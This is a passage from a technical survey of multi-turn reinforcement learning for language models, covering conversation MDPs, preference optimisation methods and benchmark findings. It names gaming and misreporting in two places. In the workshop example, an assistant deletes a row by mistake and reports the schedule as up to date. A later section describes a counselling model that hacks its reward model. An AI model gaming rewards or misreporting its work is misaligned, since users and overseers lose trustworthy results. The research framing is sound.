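The assistant replies with a draft schedule for the April workshop, in Room 12. The user answers: "No, the March one. That's in Room 40. And let's start at ten, not nine." The assistant's wrong guess has affected the next prompt. The task also continues after the first response, although the single-episode model's horizon ends there.

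A developer could paste the conversation so far into a prompt and train the model to respond to the correction, but that prompt is still fixed. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen et al., 2025) distinguishes static evaluation, where the transcript is fixed in advance, from interactive tasks, where a response changes what the model sees next. Training on a fixed transcript can teach a model to handle a correction, but it doesn't reward the model for avoiding one. Suppose raters give a confident guess 0.6 on average and a clarifying question 0.3, because the question delivers nothing yet. Single-episode training then favours guessing, even if sessions end with the right file 90% of the time when they open with a question and 50% of the time when they open with a guess.

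Nine o'clock suited the user until she saw the draft, then she changed her mind about the start time. A fixed reward function can't represent this change, or how the assistant's own messages change what she wants.

The assistant now edits the file, correcting the March row but deleting the April row by mistake. The command is text, but it changes a file outside the conversation, and the single-episode model's state doesn't include that file.

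The assistant reports that the schedule is up to date, and the user clicks the thumbs-up button without opening the file. Her rating is based only on the report, so it may not match the quality of the work in the file. She could also have closed the window without rating anything, whereas in the single-episode model every episode ends with a reward.

| Assumption | What breaks it in the session | Change that would admit it |
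|---|---|---|
| The model sees all that matters | The request doesn't say which workshop | A latent goal in the state, which makes the problem a POMDP |
| Transitions are certain | A program writes the search results | Transition probabilities for environment tokens |
| The reply does not affect later prompts | The user corrects a wrong guess | An MDP whose steps are turns |
| The horizon is one response | The task takes several responses | An episode that lasts the whole conversation |
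| Preferences stay fixed | The user moves the start time after seeing a draft | A reward that can change during the interaction |
| Every action is text | The edit changes a file | Tool actions, with the files as part of the state |
| The evaluator sees all that matters | The user rates the work without opening the file | A model of a partly informed evaluator |
| The reward arrives and is observed | The user could leave without rating | Rewards that can go unobserved |

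### Who fails to see what

Three of these assumptions are about missing information. The model doesn't observe the user's goal. The evaluator, who is the user in this session, doesn't observe what the model did. The learner, the algorithm that later adjusts the model's weights from recorded sessions, may not observe any reward.

The remedies differ too. By asking a clarifying question, the model could learn which workshop the user meant, but she still wouldn't know about the deleted row. A list of changes on her screen would show her the deletion, but she might still leave without rating. One party can also know what another doesn't, since the user knows her goal and the model has the deletion command in its context.

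Each gap also affects training differently. If the model can't observe the goal, it has to guess, and a good evaluator can still mark down wrong guesses, though a hired contractor acting as the evaluator may not know the goal either. If the evaluator can't see the deletion, training rewards both the faulty edit and the confident report about it. If the learner gets no reward, it learns nothing from that session, and the sessions that do get ratings may not be typical. A textbook POMDP covers only the first gap, because it hides the state from the decision-maker and has no separate evaluator.

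### Requests that arrive in pieces

The best evidence that the omissions matter concerns unstated goals. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026, first posted in 2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces they call shards. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and later messages supply the numbers one at a time.

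Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It revealed at most one shard per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation best. The assistant was not told that more details would follow. The conversation ended when the assistant gave a correct answer or the shards ran out, and the assistant was scored on its best answer. For comparison, the same models received each instruction in one message, in its original wording or as a bulleted list of the shards.

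Across 15 models, six tasks and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces than when it arrived whole. The drop is relative, so a model that scored 90 on whole instructions would score about 55. The bulleted list kept 95.1% of the original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. These are the scores for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the study:

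| Task | Original instruction | Bulleted list | In pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Grade-school maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times. The score in a good run (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16% on average, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models could often still solve the problem, but much less consistently.

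Splitting a task over several turns doesn't cause the loss by itself. When Laban and colleagues gave GPT-4o a German document to translate two sentences at a time, it scored 40.9, against 35.9 when it received the whole document at once. Each pair of sentences can be translated separately, so an early reply doesn't depend on information that arrives later.

Another test shows the effect of the model's own earlier replies. After the last shard, the simulated user restated the whole instruction and gave the assistant one more try. GPT-4o then scored 76.6 over four tasks, compared with 59.1 without the restatement and 90.9 when the bulleted list was the only message. The final message contained everything the model needed, so the remaining 14-point gap comes from the earlier conversation. This fits Laban and colleagues' main explanation that models answer too early, fill in missing details with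 assumptions, and then rely on their earlier wrong answers.

They expect the loss to be larger with real users, because their simulated users always supply every detail in the end. But it could also be smaller, because real users can point out wrong assumptions, as the user with the workshop schedule did, and the simulated users didn't. Such corrections may not help much in long conversations, though. In the experiments of *In-Place Feedback* (2025), models kept over 90% of their correct content as a dialogue went on but used new feedback less and less, with the sharpest decline between turns 5 and 9.

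Assistants that search for information can also fail at the search step. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applies the same three-way comparison to questions that a system answers from retrieved documents. The multi-turn loss was again widespread. Some of it arose when the system turned the conversation into a search query, and some after it had found the right evidence.

### Goals that change

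In the snowball problem, the goal stays the same and the model learns more about it. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, studied users who also change their minds. They built each conversation backwards from a benchmark problem with a checkable answer, so that the last turn always arrived at that problem. In earlier turns, the simulated user held back details, gave values and later revised them, or asked for a related task before switching. The main test used each kind of change twice, for six changes over at most seven turns.

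GPT 5.5's score fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on grade-school maths, from 80% to 71% on database queries, from 65% to 57% on web research and from 86% to 80% on software repairs. On maths, all nine models tested lost between 16% and 23% of their single-turn scores.

The software results are less reliable. GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 all fell to zero. Tack and colleagues explain that several agents, including GPT 5.1, used up their limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly looking through files. DeepSeek V3.2 was allowed 200 calls and stayed at 76%. The zeros therefore reflect the limit at least as much as how well the agents followed the user's goal. The software test also had only 50 problems, so GPT 5.5's six-point drop is a difference of three problems.

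Switching tasks lowered maths scores the most. GPT 5.5 scored 96.0% when the user held back details, 97.0% when the user revised them, and 87.5% when the user switched tasks. The small loss from held-back details suggests that newer models cope better with incomplete requests than the models in the earlier study, though that study split problems into smaller pieces. In web research, however, held-back details alone lowered GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 46%, a larger loss than all three kinds of change caused together.

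Tack and colleagues also tried restating the user's true current goal at every turn. On database queries with task switches, this raised GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when it received a single complete message. Losing track of the goal therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the 15-point loss on these queries.

Both studies score answers automatically, so they say nothing about evaluators who see too little or rewards that never arrive.

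### Is training on single turns the cause?

Training on single turns is a suspected cause of these losses, but nobody has shown that it is. Neither study trained any models. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) gave an award to the study by Laban and colleagues and pointed to a mismatch between multi-turn use and training data, which are mostly text completion or single-turn. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

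In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after single-turn reinforcement learning, telling each model to try again after a wrong answer. The share of distinct answers fell in every comparison, for example from 38.0% to 15.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 57.6% to 51.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model. A model they trained on single turns gave the same wrong answer five times in a row in about 70% of the cases it failed. Training with "try again" messages raised multi-turn success by up to 14%. This is good evidence that single-turn training makes models repeat themselves. But the maths problems were stated in full at the start, so the experiment doesn't explain why models struggle with requests spread over several messages.

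Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *ICPO*, claim that single-turn reinforcement learning worsens models' struggle with problems delivered in pieces, because it rewards confident answers. In their experiments, models did attempt answers more readily after such training, but their accuracy on these problems rose from 17.0% to 26.1% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 35.4% to 47.2% for a 7-billion one. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to better mathematics. When they added problems with missing conditions and rewarded the model for asking, hedging or declining to answer them, accuracy reached 32.8% and 55.4%. This training still used one prompt, one response and one reward, so part of the problem may lie in developers' choice of prompts and rewards rather than in the single-episode form.

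Multi-turn training doesn't always help. *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares single-turn training with several multi-turn schemes on reasoning problems and finds little benefit from the multi-turn schemes. Multi-turn training does help when the training conversations start with incomplete information. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning on whole conversations and rewards the model for correct answers and for not answering when a question can't yet be solved. This raised the benchmark score from 62.6% to 75.1%.

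Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, offer a rival explanation. They argue that models guess early as a rational response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalises evasive replies, and that a model given a vague message assumes what an average user would mean. They conclude that neither larger models nor better training can supply what the user left out. That is true of a single vague message, but by the end of the conversations that Laban and colleagues simulated, the user has supplied every detail, and models given the same details in a list reach nearly full performance.

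Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, provide more direct evidence against that conclusion. They first trained models to wait or ask when details were missing, then trained each model to give the same final answer in a conversation as it would if it received the same details in one list. Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, this closed 75–100% of the gap on maths problems, without any information about individual users.

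## How are conversations of several turns modelled?

In the workshop session, the user's second message depended on the assistant's first. Most formal models of conversation handle this dependence by keeping the MDP and making each step a whole turn, with the user's reply as part of the transition. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) develops this model for training on comparisons between conversations.

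### The multi-turn MDP

Shani and colleagues use a contextual MDP, in which every episode starts from a context that stays fixed until the episode ends. For a conversation between a model and a user, it has these parts:

- The context $c$ is the opening prompt or task, drawn from a fixed distribution.
- The state $s_h$ at turn $h$ is the conversation so far.
- The action $a_h$ is a whole message from the model.
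- The transition $p(s_{h+1} \mid c, s_h, a_h)$ appends that message and then a random reply from the user.
- The episode lasts $H$ turns and ends with the finished conversation $s_{H+1}$.
- There is no reward function. Instead, a preference model $P(s_{H+1} \succ s'_{H+1} \mid c)$ gives the probability that a judge prefers one finished conversation to another with the same context.

In the workshop session, the user's reply "No, the March one" is one sample from the transition distribution $p$. Training doesn't need a formula for $p$, only a person or program to write the user's replies. The state still leaves out what the user has in mind, so when two users who mean different workshops reply differently, the difference counts as random.

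Setting $H = 1$ gives the contextual bandit. Making each action a single token, with an environment that adds nothing, gives the single-episode model.

The KL penalty extends easily to conversations of several turns. The probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of the model's messages and the user's replies, each given the conversation so far. The user's reply probabilities are the same under the trained policy and the reference policy, so they cancel in the ratio of the two conversation probabilities. The KL divergence between the two distributions over conversations is therefore the expected sum of the divergences at each model turn. A developer can estimate it from sampled conversations without knowing the probabilities of the user's replies.

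*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar MDP with rewards in place of preferences. In this MDP, the user's reply can end the episode, for example by completing a purchase, so conversations vary in length.

### Rating a message or rating a conversation

A developer could avoid the longer horizon by treating each turn as its own single-turn problem and asking raters which of two messages is better. Shani and colleagues object that a message's quality can depend on what happens afterwards, as it did with the clarifying question in the workshop session. They give the example of a seller whose opening price looks too high on its own but makes sense as part of a plan to raise the final price.

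With invented numbers:

| Opening price | Rating of the message alone | What follows | Average sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.3 | A sale at 100 with probability 0.7, otherwise no sale | 70 |
| Fair | 0.8 | A certain sale at 60 | 60 |

Training on ratings of single messages teaches the model to open with the fair price, which earns 10 less on average than opening high. Comparing finished conversations favours the high opening, because a judge who prefers the higher sale picks the conversation with that opening 70% of the time.

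The two objectives can still lead to different choices. If the high price led to a sale only 55% of the time, it would win 55% of the comparisons but earn 55 on average instead of 60. A judge's choice shows which conversation was better but gives little information about how much better, unless the judge is less consistent when the difference is small.

Comparing conversations also gives less information for the effort it takes. Raters have to read two full conversations that may differ in subtle ways, and they give one judgement that covers every message in both. As in the credit assignment problem for shorter texts, that judgement doesn't show which parts made one conversation better.

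### When the user's reply is a matter of luck

The closed-form optimum for a single response, if applied to a whole conversation, would reweight the user's replies as well as the model's messages, even though the model does not control the user's replies.

The error appears in the two-token example, where aa earns 2, ab earns 0, and ba and bb each earn 1. Suppose the model writes only the first token, and a user writes the second, choosing a or b with equal probability. Either first token then earns 1 on average. The optimal policy therefore matches the reference policy, and the correct probability of a is 0.5.

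The formula for whole responses gives a probability of 0.61 that the first token is *a*, as it did when the model wrote both tokens. It assumes that a second *a* follows the first 88% of the time, but the user writes one only half the time. The predicted score is 1.24, while the best achievable score is 1.00. The policy from the formula scores 0.98, because it incurs a small KL penalty without increasing the expected reward.

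The correct calculation takes a soft value only over the model's own choices and a plain average over the user's replies:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s').$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best penalised return available after sending message $a$ in state $s$. It replaces $V^*(s,a)$ in the token-level formulas for the soft value and the best policy, with messages instead of tokens as actions. The mistaken formula also takes a soft value over the user's replies. A soft value is never below the plain average, and the excess grows as the outcomes vary more. For small variations it is roughly the variance divided by $2\beta$. The error therefore always favours messages with uncertain consequences, and it grows as the penalty weakens.

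The formula's error can be large, as a haggling example shows. Let the reward be the sale price divided by 100, let the reference policy open with the high price half the time and the fair price otherwise, and set $\beta = 0.1$. The correct policy opens high 73% of the time, but the formula gives 97%. If the chance of a sale at the high price falls to 50%, the fair price becomes the better opening and the correct policy opens high only 27% of the time. The formula still gives 96%, because it treats a sale as something the model can choose.

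Training can introduce the same mistake even if nobody writes down the formula. Suppose a developer collects conversations from the reference policy, keeps those that ended in a sale, and trains the model to imitate its own messages in them. The high opening appears in 35 of every 85 successful conversations, so the model learns to use it 41% of the time, less often than before. The estimate is wrong in the other direction because the filter removes the unlucky conversations and ignores the size of the sale.

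### Multi-turn preference optimisation

The main algorithm of Shani and colleagues, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), works directly with comparisons between conversations and doesn't assume that a hidden reward explains them. The Bradley–Terry model does assume this, so it can't represent a judge whose preferences go in a circle, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Then no response is best, but there can still be a mixture of responses that no other policy beats more than half the time.

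MTPO searches for that policy by treating training as a game between two policies, where each is trained to produce the preferred conversation. Both are subject to a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy, with a coefficient $\alpha$ that plays the role of $\beta$. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. The game is symmetric, and its penalised version has a single equilibrium, in which both players follow the same policy. The algorithm approaches that policy in four steps.

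1. Have the current policy $\pi_t$ hold pairs of conversations from the same context, and ask the preference model which of the two is better. Playing a policy against itself in this way is called self-play.
2. Score each message by how often it leads to a win. The preference-based Q-function is

$$Q^{\pi_t}(s_h,a_h) = \mathbb{E}\Big[P(s_{H+1} \succ \pi_t) - \alpha \sum_{h'=h}^{H} \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})[s_{h'}] \;\Big|\; s_h, a_h\Big].$$

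The first term is the probability that the finished conversation beats a fresh conversation by the same policy. The second is the penalty from this turn to the end.

3. Update the policy at every state with a learning rate $\eta$:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)^{\alpha\eta}\; \pi_t(a \mid s)^{1-\alpha\eta}\; e^{\eta\, Q^{\pi_t}(s,a)}.$$

This is a form of mirror descent, which improves the policy while limiting how much each step can change it. The first two factors keep the new policy near the reference policy and the current one, and the third favours messages that win.

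4. Repeat with the new policy as its own opponent.

The opponent in step 2 always starts from the opening prompt, even when the algorithm is scoring a message at turn 4. So the best possible message in a bad conversation still gets a low score if the policy's other conversations usually go better.

In the haggling example, suppose the policy initially opens with each price half the time, and the judge always prefers the higher sale and breaks ties by a coin toss. Against another conversation sampled from the policy, a sale at 100 wins 82.5% of the time, a sale at 60 wins 40% of the time, and no sale wins 7.5% of the time. The high opening therefore scores 0.7 × 0.825 + 0.3 × 0.075 = 0.60, and the fair opening scores 0.40. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 5$, one update raises the probability of opening high from 50% to 73%. The next two updates raise it to 82% and 85%, and it eventually settles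 at 88%.

The policy at which it settles satisfies

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

The optimal policy for several turns has the same form as the single-turn optimum, with a Q-function in place of the reward. The Q-function averages over the user's possible replies before the exponential is applied, so a response isn't overweighted because of a few lucky replies.

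Shani and colleagues prove that MTPO converges to the equilibrium, with a KL distance of at most $32HB^2/(\alpha^2(t+1))$ after $t$ updates, where $H$ is the number of turns and $B$ bounds the size of the Q-values. The proof assumes a policy stored as a table, with an exact score for every message in every state. The bound is also loose, since with five turns, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $B = 1$, it is still about 1 after 16,000 updates.

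The version for neural networks differs from the one the theorem covers. It samples two conversations per context, trains a critic to estimate the value of each turn, and updates the policy by policy gradient. It drops the term that keeps the new policy near the current one and relies on the reference penalty for stability. The critic gives one value per message, so every token in a message gets the same credit. A variant, MTPO-τ, uses a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy as both player and opponent. Shani and colleagues also define multi-turn RLHF, which uses the same procedure with a Bradley–Terry reward on the finished conversation.

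### What the experiments found

Nobody had a suitable dataset of human comparisons between conversations, so Shani and colleagues built a simulated one called Education Dialogue. They used Google's Gemini Ultra to write conversations in which a teacher explains a topic to a student whose learning preference, such as discussion over lectures, is unknown to the teacher at the start. They fine-tuned small T5 models on these conversations to play each role, and Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences between finished conversations.

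The experiments compared the multi-turn methods with two kinds of single-turn training. In one, the judge compared two replies by their expected effect on the rest of the conversation. In the other, the algorithm continued the conversation from each reply to the end, and the judge compared the completed conversations. The figures below show how strongly Gemini Ultra, acting as judge, preferred the first-named method to the second on average, based on 1,000 conversations per method. "Single-turn RLHF" refers to the first kind of single-turn training.

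| Comparison | Teacher with 770 million parameters | Teacher with 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO-τ against single-turn RLHF | 72% | 93–95% |
| MTPO-τ against multi-turn RLHF | 71% | 86% |
| MTPO-τ against the supervised model | 91% | 96% |

The second row gives a range because the published table's two entries for that pair add up to 102% instead of 100%.

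With the smaller teacher, conversation-level rewards barely beat turn-level ones until MTPO replaced the Bradley–Terry reward. The two kinds of single-turn training also performed about equally with a smaller judge. The version that saw how the conversations ended won 48.5% of the time against the version that didn't. This result counts against the simplest explanation for why single-turn judges fail, which is that they can't see the future. Shani and colleagues suggest instead that the continuations come from an old policy and become misleading as training changes it. Their results fit this explanation, but they didn't run a test that separates the two.

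In the second test, Car Dealer, the model sells a car to a simulated customer and the reward is the sale price. Each figure is an average over five runs, with an interval of ±0.2 to ±0.3.

| Training signal | Method | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Exact prices | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 58.4 |
| Exact preferences | MTPO | 57.1 |
| Model fitted to preference data | Multi-turn RLHF | 53.2 |
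| Model fitted to preference data | MTPO | 58.6 |

MTPO did nearly as well as training on the price itself, although comparisons carry less information. It also scored higher with a fitted preference model than with exact preferences. This is odd and suggests that some of these gaps come from details of training rather than the objective. The 5.4-point gap between MTPO and multi-turn RLHF is hard to attribute to a better objective, because the preferences came from a Bradley–Terry model, as RLHF assumes.

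In Education Dialogue, Gemini Ultra generated the conversations, labelled the preferences and judged the results. The experiment shows that MTPO can learn what Gemini Ultra prefers in a lesson. Shani and colleagues acknowledge this and call the work a proof of concept on small models.

### Averaging over the rest of the conversation

Other researchers keep a reward for the finished conversation and look for more efficient ways to work out which messages contributed to it. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) addresses a problem with the common shortcut of putting the conversation into the prompt and training only the last reply. An earlier policy wrote the assistant's previous messages, so the trained model learns to respond to a history it wouldn't have produced. This mismatch between training and use is called covariate shift.

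Their algorithm, REFUEL, has the current policy hold the conversation up to a random turn, sample two replies, and finish the conversation from each. It then fits the new policy by least squares:

$$\Big(\tfrac{1}{\eta}\Big[\ln \tfrac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_t(a \mid s)} - \ln \tfrac{\pi(a' \mid s)}{\pi_t(a' \mid s)}\Big] - \big[r(s_{H+1}) - r(s'_{H+1})\big]\Big)^2.$$

The difference between the two final rewards is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the difference between the two Q-values. In the haggling example, a high opening gets a reward 0.4 higher than a fair one when the customer accepts (probability 0.7) and 0.6 lower when the customer refuses (probability 0.3). Least squares fits the average of its targets, 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.1, which is the true difference. With $\eta = 10$, one update from equal probabilities gives a 73% chance of opening high, which is the optimum at $\beta =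 0.1$.

Gao and colleagues prove that REFUEL can match any policy that the training conversations cover well, if the regression is accurate. In their experiments, Llama-3.1-70B-it simulated the user and GPT-4 compared the conversations. REFUEL's advantage over single-turn methods was larger at later turns, as expected from the covariate-shift argument. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with REFUEL outperformed Llama-3.1-70B-it in long dialogues.

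REFUEL needs to restart a conversation from the middle with a different reply. Gao and colleagues call this trivial for text, because the program can feed any partial conversation back to the model. This also works with a simulated user, but a real user can't return to an earlier point as if they hadn't seen the first reply.

Jiang and colleagues avoid replaying by learning the Q-function from logs. In each round, the developer records the outcomes of the current policy's conversations with users, then trains a reward model to predict the final outcome from the conversation so far and the next message. If 70 of 100 logged high openings led to a full-price sale and the rest to no sale, the predicted value of a high opening is 0.7. Ordinary single-turn GRPO then trains the policy with this predictor as its reward, which reduces the multi-turn problem to a series of single-turn ones whose rewards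 take later turns into account. A classical theorem guarantees that a policy which improves on the expected Q-value in every state is at least as good over the whole conversation.

*ArCHer* (2024) divides the work in the same way. A critic at the level of messages estimates the value of each message, and a policy at the level of tokens learns to write messages that the critic scores highly. ArCHer's critic, however, learns from its own estimate of the next state's value instead of waiting for the end of the conversation. This lets ArCHer reuse conversations from older policies, but Jiang and colleagues argue that it makes training harder to keep stable.

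They tested both on six negotiation tasks, with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on each side. Each of the four rounds produced 400 conversations. A discount factor of 0.9 per turn favoured quick agreements, so the figures below reflect both the deal and the number of turns it took. "Each turn alone" is GRPO that ignores everything after the current message, and "turn-level critic" is an offline version of ArCHer's method.

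| Task | Before training | Each turn alone | Turn-level critic | Repeated single-turn training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of second-hand goods | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Dividing items | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Sharing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Terms of a job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Project with several issues | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

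Their method did best on five of the six tasks, though the averages cover only three runs, with standard errors of up to 0.06. Training each turn alone still produced about 60% of the improvement on average, and nearly all of it on second-hand goods, the task closest to the haggling example. Looking ahead helped more in tasks where the two sides negotiated several issues. There the trained model learned to trade things worth less to it for things worth more, and to reveal its own priorities less often.

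The discount explains only part of the gain, because the undiscounted rewards rose on all six tasks too. But if the initial policy almost never reaches a deal, the logs contain almost nothing to learn from. They also contain little information about messages the deployed policy rarely sends, so Jiang and colleagues suggest deliberately varying the tone and length of its messages.

### Extending direct preference optimisation

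Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model, so it can't average over replies in the same way. It relies on the normalising constant $Z(x)$ cancelling when it compares two responses to the same prompt. In a conversation, each turn has its own state $s_h$ and constant $Z(s_h)$. Two conversations visit different states after the first reply, so the later constants don't cancel.

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, change the penalty to restore the cancellation. Instead of penalising unusual messages in each state, they penalise a change in how often the policy reaches each combination of state and message. This quantity is the state–action occupancy. The formula for the best occupancy has one constant $Z$ for all states. To cancel it between conversations of different lengths, they also divide each conversation's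 reward by a factor that depends on its length. The result, DMPO, is the ordinary loss with a weight on each turn, counting turns from $t = 0$ in a conversation of $T$ turns:

$$\phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

With five turns and $\gamma = 0.9$, the messages have weights 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16 in the loss, so early messages count most. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, the loss approaches the single-turn loss on the first message.

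This fixes the constants but does not remove the luck error. The formula for the best occupancy multiplies each state's frequency by a factor that grows with its reward, even for states the policy reaches only because the user happened to reply well. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no policy that produces these frequencies, since each new state contains a reply from the environment, but they describe the loss as a good approximation. They report better results than earlier losses on a simulated shop, elementary science experiments and household tasks in text. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) uses DMPO to train agents that work in a computer terminal, because ordinary direct preference optimisation treats the whole sequence as one step.

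### Feedback on two timescales

*MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) treats the scarcity of long-term feedback as the main problem. A service may collect a rating on every reply but learn only once a week whether the user came back. The method trains a lower-level policy on the plentiful short-term feedback and uses the scarce long-term feedback to train an upper-level policy that chooses among versions of the lower-level one. In a numerical example where short-term data determines 49 of 50 parameters, this cuts the long-term data needed by about 98%, not counting the short-term data.

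In their test on conversations, the upper level set the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness for each type of user, such as a child or an expert. The language model then held a five-turn conversation with a simulated user, and another model judged whether that user was satisfied. Adapting the balance to the user gave the best results for the whole conversation. Optimising each reply separately did worse, because some replies that were acceptable individually added up to a harmful conversation.

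Both levels of the framework are bandits, and contexts are assumed to arrive independently, so it cannot represent a reply that changes what the user says next. It does capture the gap between immediate and delayed feedback, which is enough for choosing a general style for a user but not for planning a negotiation. Rastogi and colleagues leave stateful policies to future work.

### Scoring whole conversations, and gaming the score

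A policy trained in a multi-turn MDP with a learned reward is limited by the quality of the model that scores the conversations. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *MUSIC* that common preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs and of conversations that differ only in the last reply. A reward model fitted to these datasets is therefore trained on few examples of conversations that are better or worse throughout.

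Their remedy is to generate such pairs, with Gemini 1.5 Pro playing both the user and the assistant. In the worse conversation, a hidden instruction at each turn tells the assistant to answer a slightly different question. They added 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model. This model and one trained only on ordinary pairs were each used to choose among candidate replies over three turns, and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the conversations chosen by the first. Accuracy on a mostly single-turn benchmark also rose slightly, from 85.7% to 87.2%.

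Gemini both made the training pairs and judged the outcome, so some of the gain may reflect its preferences. The pairs also don't cover delayed effects, because each bad conversation is bad at every turn. The difficult case for a reward model is a message that looks poor but leads to a better outcome later, like the high opening price.

A longer horizon doesn't stop a model from exploiting flaws in its reward either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, October 2026) studied this in a model trained to counsel patients, with a reward model based on psychologists' preferences and an outside benchmark to measure quality. Under single-turn training, the reward kept rising while the benchmark score rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of replies started with "Okay", up from almost none.

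Multi-turn training might help because the reward model sees the policy's earlier replies and can mark down a repeated opening. In one experiment, the policy wrote up to four replies to a patient played by DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. The reward model scored each reply, and the average became the reward for every token in the conversation. As in single-turn training, the benchmark score rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and some of the same bad habits appeared, such as asking several questions at once. Adding a penalty for each bad habit as it appeared kept the benchmark score high in both settings.

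This comparison is good evidence that extra turns alone don't stop reward hacking. The reward was still an average of scores for single replies, so the comparison doesn't test conversation-level feedback in the sense of Shani and colleagues. Judges who compared finished conversations might have noticed the repetition or introduced flaws of their own. In the single-turn setting, retraining the reward model on 15,000 pairs that targeted the known habits didn't help, because the policy learned new ways to exploit it.

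### Who plays the user?

During training, a language model can generate its own responses but not a real user's reactions to them, so nearly all of these experiments used another language model to simulate the user. In the MDP, this replaces the true transition $p$ with a simulated one, and the algorithm finds the best policy for that simulation.

Small errors in imitating users can change which message is best. Suppose a simulated customer accepts the high price 70% of the time, while real customers accept it 55% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, training in the simulator leads the model to open high 73% of the time, when it should do so 38% of the time with real customers. The KL penalty doesn't reveal the problem, because it measures how unusual the model's messages are, not how users respond to them. Optimisation may also make the error worse by steering conversations towards situations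 where the simulated user is too agreeable, since the policy gets more reward there.

Some errors come from the instructions given to simulators. Li and colleagues adapt a prompt from earlier work in which the model is asked to pretend to be the user and write the next question. The simulated user therefore always has another question, and never walks away, loses patience or says that the problem is solved. A policy trained against it gets no signal about these reactions, even though the multi-turn MDP can represent them all.

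Jiang and colleagues think faithful simulators are hard to build, so they propose learning from logs of real conversations instead. They would run each new policy in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions of a product, and learn the Q-function from the recorded outcomes. In their own experiments, a language model took the place of the users, although the training algorithm never queried it. Learning from real users removes the error in $p$, but each round of training then requires a deployment lasting days or weeks, and customers receive unproven messages.

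## What changes when the model uses tools?

To call a tool, the model writes a search query or a command in an agreed format, with special tokens marking its start and end. A program runs it and adds the result to the context as environment tokens, and the model continues from there. Developers call a model that works through a task this way an agent. The multi-turn MDP can already describe an agent, with the program's output in place of the user's reply, but many papers on agents use a POMDP instead.

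### One response against many actions

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) build their survey, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, around the change from an MDP to a POMDP. They describe preference fine-tuning as a degenerate MDP with a single step, and agent training as a POMDP.

| Part | Preference fine-tuning | Agent training |
|---|---|---|
| State | One prompt | The full state of the world, $s_t$ |
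| What the model sees | The whole state | An observation $o_t = O(s_t)$ |
| Actions | Text | Text and tool calls |
| Transitions | Certain, and the episode ends | Random: $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ |
| Reward | One score for the response | A task reward on completion, optional smaller rewards for progress, otherwise 0 |
| Horizon | 1 | More than 1 |
| Discount | 1 | Between 0 and 1 |

The preference column is the contextual bandit, with the whole response as one action.

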